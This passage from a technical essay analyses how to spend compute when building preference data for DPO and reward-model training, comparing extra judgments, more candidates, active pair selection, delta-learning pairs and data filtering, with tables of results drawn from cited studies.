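| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

Under plain DPO, each percentage point of wrong labels costs about 0.4 points of win rate up to 20%, and about 0.7 beyond that.

These figures can be used to estimate roughly what an extra judgment is worth. In the next table, the normal model gives the share of highest-against-lowest pairs with the wrong label, assuming all judge error is random. The plain DPO results then give the win rate at that share of wrong labels. Compute is for λ = 1.

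| Candidates × judgments of each | Compute | Wrong labels, σ_e = σ_q | Implied win rate | Wrong labels, σ_e = 2σ_q | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 1 | 8 | 11% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 × 1 | 12 | 6% | 48% | 20% | 42% |
| 4 × 2 | 12 | 6% | 48% | 17% | 43% |
| 10 × 1 | 20 | 3% | 49% | 15% | 44% |
| 4 × 4 | 20 | 3% | 49% | 11% | 46% |

Judging all four candidates a second time adds about 2 points of win rate with the more precise judge and 4 with the noisier one. With the more precise judge, spending the same compute on two more candidates corrects the labels about as well, and the larger pool also contains a better response to choose. The second judgment corrects the labels better than the extra candidates do only with the noisier judge.

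These estimates of the harm from judge error are probably too high. The experiment reversed labels at random, including on pairs with an obvious winner. Random judge error mostly reverses labels on pairs that are close in quality, where a mistake should do less harm.

The two special losses also removed the damage from random reversals for almost no extra compute, leaving little for a second judgment to repair. Detecting wrong labels doesn't fully explain their benefit, because RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the reversed pairs, along with 11–13% of the others, and both losses beat plain DPO even when no labels had been reversed. The original labels contain some errors, and milder training on doubtful pairs may itself help.

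Systematic errors are harder to correct this way because the model also learns the judge's bias. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, RW-DPO removed about half of the extra estimation error that random reversals caused. It removed just over a quarter when the reversals depended on an irrelevant feature of the responses, as they would with a judge that favours longer responses.

Pairs with no real winner also seem to harm training. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with ties, PLC-DPO's lead over plain DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. A pipeline that uses plain DPO should therefore drop tied pairs instead of picking a winner at random.

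### Which goal predicts the result

Of the three goals defined at the start, the quality of the chosen response predicts training results best, as long as the rejected response is clearly worse. In the pool of 400, pairing the highest scorer with another excellent response gave only 28.4%. The delta learning hypothesis, that a gap between two weak responses can still teach a stronger model, is a partial exception to the importance of the chosen response's quality. A correct label is necessary but predicts little else, since even perfectly labelled pairs gave results that differed by several points in the programming experiments. The widest possible gap predicts results worst. The evidence comes mostly from models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters trained with DPO or similar methods, and outside programming the evaluators were language models.

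The earlier calculations moved judgments to the bottom of the pool, or kept sampling, to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, but a wider gap barely improves training. The rejected response only has to be clearly worse than the chosen one, and one rough score is usually enough to establish that. With four or five candidates, the usual rule of rejecting the lowest scorer is harmless, because that response is only about one standard deviation below the mean. With twenty or more, the pipeline should take the rejected response from a random five and use any further judgments on the candidates near the top.

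## Should the budget go to more prompts or to more work on each prompt?

A developer making a whole dataset also chooses the number of prompts. With *P* prompts, generating and judging take

$$C = P\,n(1+\lambda m)$$

At λ = 1, a budget of 60,000 units covers 15,000 prompts with two candidates judged once each, 7,500 prompts with four candidates judged once each, or 1,000 prompts with twenty candidates judged twice each. If a filter keeps a share *s* of the prompts, each pair that reaches training takes *n*(1 + λ*m*)/*s* units.

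*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) recommends dividing the budget according to which resource is scarce. If labels are scarce, as with human annotators, each comparison should draw on more candidates. If judging takes little compute and generation is the bottleneck, each comparison should use fewer candidates, and more comparisons should be collected. The paper underestimates how many comparisons a tournament needs to find the best of *N* candidates. It allows log₂ *N*, which is the number of rounds, not matches.

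### A new pair or a second opinion

Suppose each prompt has two candidates and a judge that picks the better one with probability *a*. Reversing a share 1 − *a* of the labels multiplies the average signal by 2*a* − 1 but leaves the random variation about as large. Measuring the signal equally well then takes 1/(2*a* − 1)² times as many labels, so a simple measure of each label's worth relative to a perfect one is (2*a* − 1)². This assumes that wrong labels fall at random, that any single pair carries little information, and that each additional pair adds as much as the first.

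With *a* = 0.7, a label is worth 0.16. A majority of three independent votes is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, which makes the label worth 0.32. If making a pair costs as much as *g* judgments, new pairs are the better use of compute when

$$\frac{0.16}{g+1} > \frac{0.323}{g+3}$$

which means *g* below about 0.97. Two candidates take 2 units and a comparison takes λ, so new pairs win only if λ is above about 2.1. If each vote instead requires a separate score for each candidate, the threshold is about 1.03.

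| Accuracy of one vote | Worth of the label | Accuracy of three votes | Worth of the label | New pairs win if making one costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.648 | 0.09 | 0.68 judgments |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.784 | 0.32 | 0.97 judgments |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.896 | 0.63 | 1.7 judgments |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.972 | 0.89 | 4.1 judgments |

Repeating a judgment adds less when the judge is better. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) similarly concluded that when labels cost much more than examples, labeling many examples once is better, provided the crowd workers are good enough.

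Real votes are also correlated, which favours new pairs. Suppose that all three votes copy one verdict with probability *c* and are otherwise independent, so that *c* is the correlation between any two. At *a* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.5, the majority is right only 74.2% of the time, and new pairs are the better choice whenever making one takes less compute than 3.3 judgments. Correlation therefore reverses the answer at λ = 1, where making a pair takes as much compute as two judgments. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) shows more generally that, with a correlation of ρ, it takes *n*₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − *n*₀ρ) judgments to match *n*₀ independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, it takes six votes to match three independent ones, and no number of votes can match five.

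Stopping early strengthens the case for repeated votes. The third vote can change the result only if the first two disagree, which happens 42% of the time when votes are independent and *a* = 0.7. Skipping it when the first two agree lowers the average number of votes from 3 to 2.42, and the threshold for *g* falls from 0.97 to 0.40.

In practice, judging has often cost more than sampling. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) reports that each training round cost about $6,000 for sampling five responses to each of 100,000 prompts and about $34,000 for GPT-4 to score them. Sampling cost 0.18 times as much as judging, which is well within the range where adding new prompts is better than doing more work on each one. Human labels are similar, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

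*ActiveLab* (2023) is a counterexample. In its experiments on training classifiers, relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong, even though there were far more unlabelled examples than the budget could cover. The simple model gives a different result because it repeats every label and never runs short of useful new examples, whereas ActiveLab chooses which labels to repeat. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) also finds that rechecking suspect labels works better than rechecking labels at random.

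### Pairs that need no judge

Labeling a pair takes the least compute when the label is based on which model wrote each response. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on pairs of weak responses can improve a stronger model. In a toy test, they defined quality as the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 per response on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs where a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1. DPO on pairs where both responses had three headings barely changed the average.

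They also prove a version for a simple classifier that learns from two teachers. The stronger teacher is closer to the truth, so the difference between the teachers points partly towards the truth, however weak both are. In high dimensions, the teachers' errors rarely line up with the student's, so they usually don't cancel the benefit.

In the full-scale test, Geng and colleagues rebuilt the preference data for Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The original responses came from many strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. For the new data, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. This took about 6% of the original generation compute and no judgments. Training on the new data raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original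 data.

GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. If GPT-4o were always right, each corrected label would be worth 2.7 times as much under the simple formula. But when Geng and colleagues relabelled the pairs with GPT-4o, the average was 62.9. Either GPT-4o's labels were little better than the originals, or the dataset already had more pairs than the model could use, which would break the assumption that every pair adds equally. In either case, relabelling wasn't worth the extra compute.

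To find out how large the gap must be, they tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen responses also stopped helping much once they matched the trained model's own level, which qualifies Pan and colleagues' finding that the chosen response matters most. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model left the trained model worse than before.

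### Which two of thirty responses to judge

A pipeline can also generate many responses and judge only two. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a system for testing rules that choose the two. It handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each write a response.
2. A reward model predicts every response's quality. It consists of a fixed 4-billion-parameter model with twenty small networks on top. Their average is the prediction, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty.
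3. A selection rule picks two responses for each prompt.
4. Qwen3 235B scores those two on four criteria, and the higher average wins.
5. The system retrains the small networks on all the labels so far and moves to the next batch.

The judge gives its scores without reasoning first. On existing UltraFeedback pairs, it agreed with the recorded preference 76.7% of the time without reasoning and 73.5% with it. Reasoning was also about fifteen times slower.

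Three of the rules come from dueling bandit theory. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Double Thompson Sampling draws a plausible score for each response and picks the highest-scoring one, then draws new scores to pick the second. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the response it is least certain to beat.

Melikidze and colleagues added two rules meant to select pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) pairs the highest-scoring response in one set of plausible scores with the lowest-scoring response in another. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other.

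They applied every rule to the same 60,000 or so UltraFeedback prompts, then trained Tülu 3's starting model on each dataset. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2 for DPO, and measured on RewardBench 2 for reward models.

| Rule | Responses judged | Average score, chosen and rejected | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
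|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.52 and 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four random responses, with another of the four | 4 | 4.75 and 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Highest and lowest of all | 30 | 4.93 and 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, as in delta learning | 0 | 4.55 and 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 and 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 2 | 4.86 and 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
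| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 and 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 and 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 and 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

With DPO, all three dueling-bandit rules did worse than random pairs. InfoMax mostly chose small, erratic models because their quality was hardest to predict. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses but paired each with another excellent one, which shows that a method can be good at finding the best candidate without being good at making pairs.

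The unjudged Qwen pairs had an average gap of 1.6 points but worked better for DPO than pairs with gaps of 2.6 to 3.3, so here too the widest gap was not the best. The Qwen pairs were very poor for training a reward model, though, probably because their responses came from only two models.

The headline figures for the two new rules may be somewhat lucky. Over five random seeds, the DPO gain averaged 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB. Their reward-model gains averaged 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as the 27.8 for random pairs. Their advantage in reward modelling is therefore doubtful, but their advantage in DPO is much larger than the variation between seeds.

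The answer also depends on the training method. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model, the best-of-four rule gained 18.1 points, the same as DRTS, and random pairs gained 16.6. The simple rules needed large datasets to achieve these gains.

### Does the saving include generation?

Melikidze and colleagues report equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 pairs from random selection, the best-of-four rule or the dueling-bandit rules. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match a full dataset made without active selection.

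The one-sixth counts labels and leaves out generation, and Melikidze and colleagues say themselves that the gains are mainly in annotation. For the whole prompt set, they estimate 600 GPU-hours for generating thirty responses per prompt, 600 for judging them all and 32 for running the selection loop. They judged everything in advance so that they could compare rules. A real pipeline would generate and judge only what its rule required, and scaling their estimates in proportion gives:

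| Rule | Pairs | Generating | Judging and selecting | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 60,000 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Best of four | 60,000 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Highest and lowest of thirty | 60,000 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| DRTS | 60,000 | 600 | 72 | 672 |
| DRTS | 10,000 | 100 | 12 | 112 |

Ten thousand DRTS pairs thus take 30% less compute than 60,000 best-of-four pairs, and 40% more than 60,000 random ones. They train a better model with DPO, but the saving in compute is far smaller than the reduction in labels. The unjudged Qwen pairs give even better results, and 60,000 of them would take only about 10 GPU-hours if compute scales with parameter count.

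Human labels change the comparison because they can cost more than generation. At the prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collecting 50,000 fewer labels saves $5,000 to $35,000. Generating the responses for 10,000 DRTS pairs costs about $300, assuming $3 per GPU-hour.

Using fewer models can reduce the compute needed for generation. In a separate test, DRTS gained 11.2 points with all thirty models, 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest, 7.3 with the fifteen smallest and only 1.7 with the fifteen largest. Melikidze and colleagues recommend a small but diverse pool. But the five largest models account for about 70% of all the parameters, so the ten-model pool saves less compute than its size suggests. The fifteen smallest account for under 5%, so that pool seems to gain more for the compute it uses.

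### Judging pairs and then discarding them

Other methods judge every candidate but train on a small fraction of them. Yao and colleagues kept 1,871 of their 54,236 candidates. A response counted as good if its helpfulness, factuality and conciseness scores were all at least 7 out of 10, and as bad if all were at most 4. The three scores also had to be close together. Before applying these limits, the pipeline subtracted up to 0.15 from every score for flaws the critic found.

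Their 13.8 GPU-hours include the discarded candidates. They compare this with 2.0 GPU-hours for DPO on 10,000 ready-made pairs, but that figure covers only training, so the comparison overstates the filter's relative compute use. Each pair still took a lot of compute, because only 614 of 13,559 prompts had both a good and a bad response, and these yielded 742 pairs. Generating and judging took 64 GPU-seconds per pair, compared with 3.5 if every prompt had supplied one.

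The fairest comparison for the filtered set is the full pool, since both require the same generation and judging. Yao and colleagues trained mainly with KTO, a method that uses single responses labelled good or bad. The starting model scored 7.41 out of ten on MT-Bench. Training on the full pool lowered this to 7.05, while training on the filtered set raised it to 7.50. More than half of the difference between the two sets depends on the critic, because 2,043 responses selected without it reached only 7.24, a surprisingly large effect for such small deductions. DPO on the 742 pairs reached 7.35, below the starting model, and a repeat with Llama 3.1 8B also ended slightly below its starting score.

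In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) filter prompts instead of responses. They score all the candidates for each prompt and calculate the average and variance of the scores. They drop the one-third of prompts with the highest variance, then keep the half of the remainder with the higher averages. The remaining 33% of the data consists of prompts whose responses are all fairly good.

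| Training data, Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval win rate with DPO | AlpacaEval win rate with SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random 33% | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| Selected 33% | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| All | 18.2% | 17.5% |

The right row for comparison depends on when the developer gets the labels. If the same automatic judge both filters and labels, the developer has already used compute on the discarded prompts, so the selected third should be compared with the full dataset. It does better than the full dataset with SimPO but not with DPO. If people label only the prompts that pass the filter, the selected third should be compared with the random third, and it does clearly better.

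The cost estimate from Lee, Kim and colleagues covers only the second case. They put a human label at $0.67 and an automatic score at $0.005. At those prices, scoring three prompts and labelling one would cost about $0.69, compared with $2.01 for labelling all three. Neither total includes the cost of generating the candidates. The saving is hypothetical because the experiments reused existing labels.

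The preference for low variance seems to contradict *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where large gaps worked best. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) also recommends labelling pairs with small predicted gaps, and spending more of the label budget in early training rounds. Label noise may partly explain the disagreement. The 2024 study used a synthetic oracle whose verdicts defined the right answer, so even its closest pairs had correct labels, whereas a fallible judge makes most of its mistakes on close pairs. The methods also select different things, since the data map is used to choose which prompts to keep and DRTS chooses two responses within each prompt.

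Adding unfiltered pairs can be a poor use of money. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved a reward model, while 290,000 pairs from the curated pool were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Those 290,000 were 1.8% of a mixture of 16 million pairs, so their cost also depends on how much of the curation work was needed to produce them.

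### Near-ties, and when to stop judging

In Lee's study of human preferences, six of the 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes in Chatbot Arena (18%) were near-ties, meaning that people preferred the better model at most 60% of the time. The share of near-ties was 14% for image generators and 41% for models that write code. These figures average over many prompts, so they don't show how often two responses to one prompt are equally good.

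If people prefer the better option with probability ½ + δ, a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about 2.63/δ² judgments. That is 66 judgments at 70% preference, 263 at 60% and about 1,050 at 55%. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate δ before committing to more. A pilot of that size makes sense for choosing between two generating models, which affects every pair in the dataset, but not for a single pair.

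Lee also tried moving judgments towards the types of prompt on which early votes showed the clearest preferences. This didn't help in replays of Chatbot Arena votes, because the differences were small and spread across all prompts. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

A split vote on a pair is a good reason to consider stopping work on that pair. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 55% of the time on the other half, which are near-ties. If two independent votes agree, the label is right 84% of the time. If they split, the pair has a 73% chance of being a near-tie, and a third vote gives a label that is right only 64% of the time. By the simple formula, that label is worth 0.08.

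The alternative is to drop the pair and put the compute into new ones, each judged twice and kept only if the votes agree. For the compute of one judgment, this yields about 0.03 at λ = 0.27, 0.08 at λ = 1 and 0.12 at λ = 4. A pipeline should therefore ask for the third vote if its judge uses little compute, and drop the pair when the first two votes disagree if its judge uses a lot. The calculation overstates the value of the third vote, because the model learns little from even a correct label on a near-tie.
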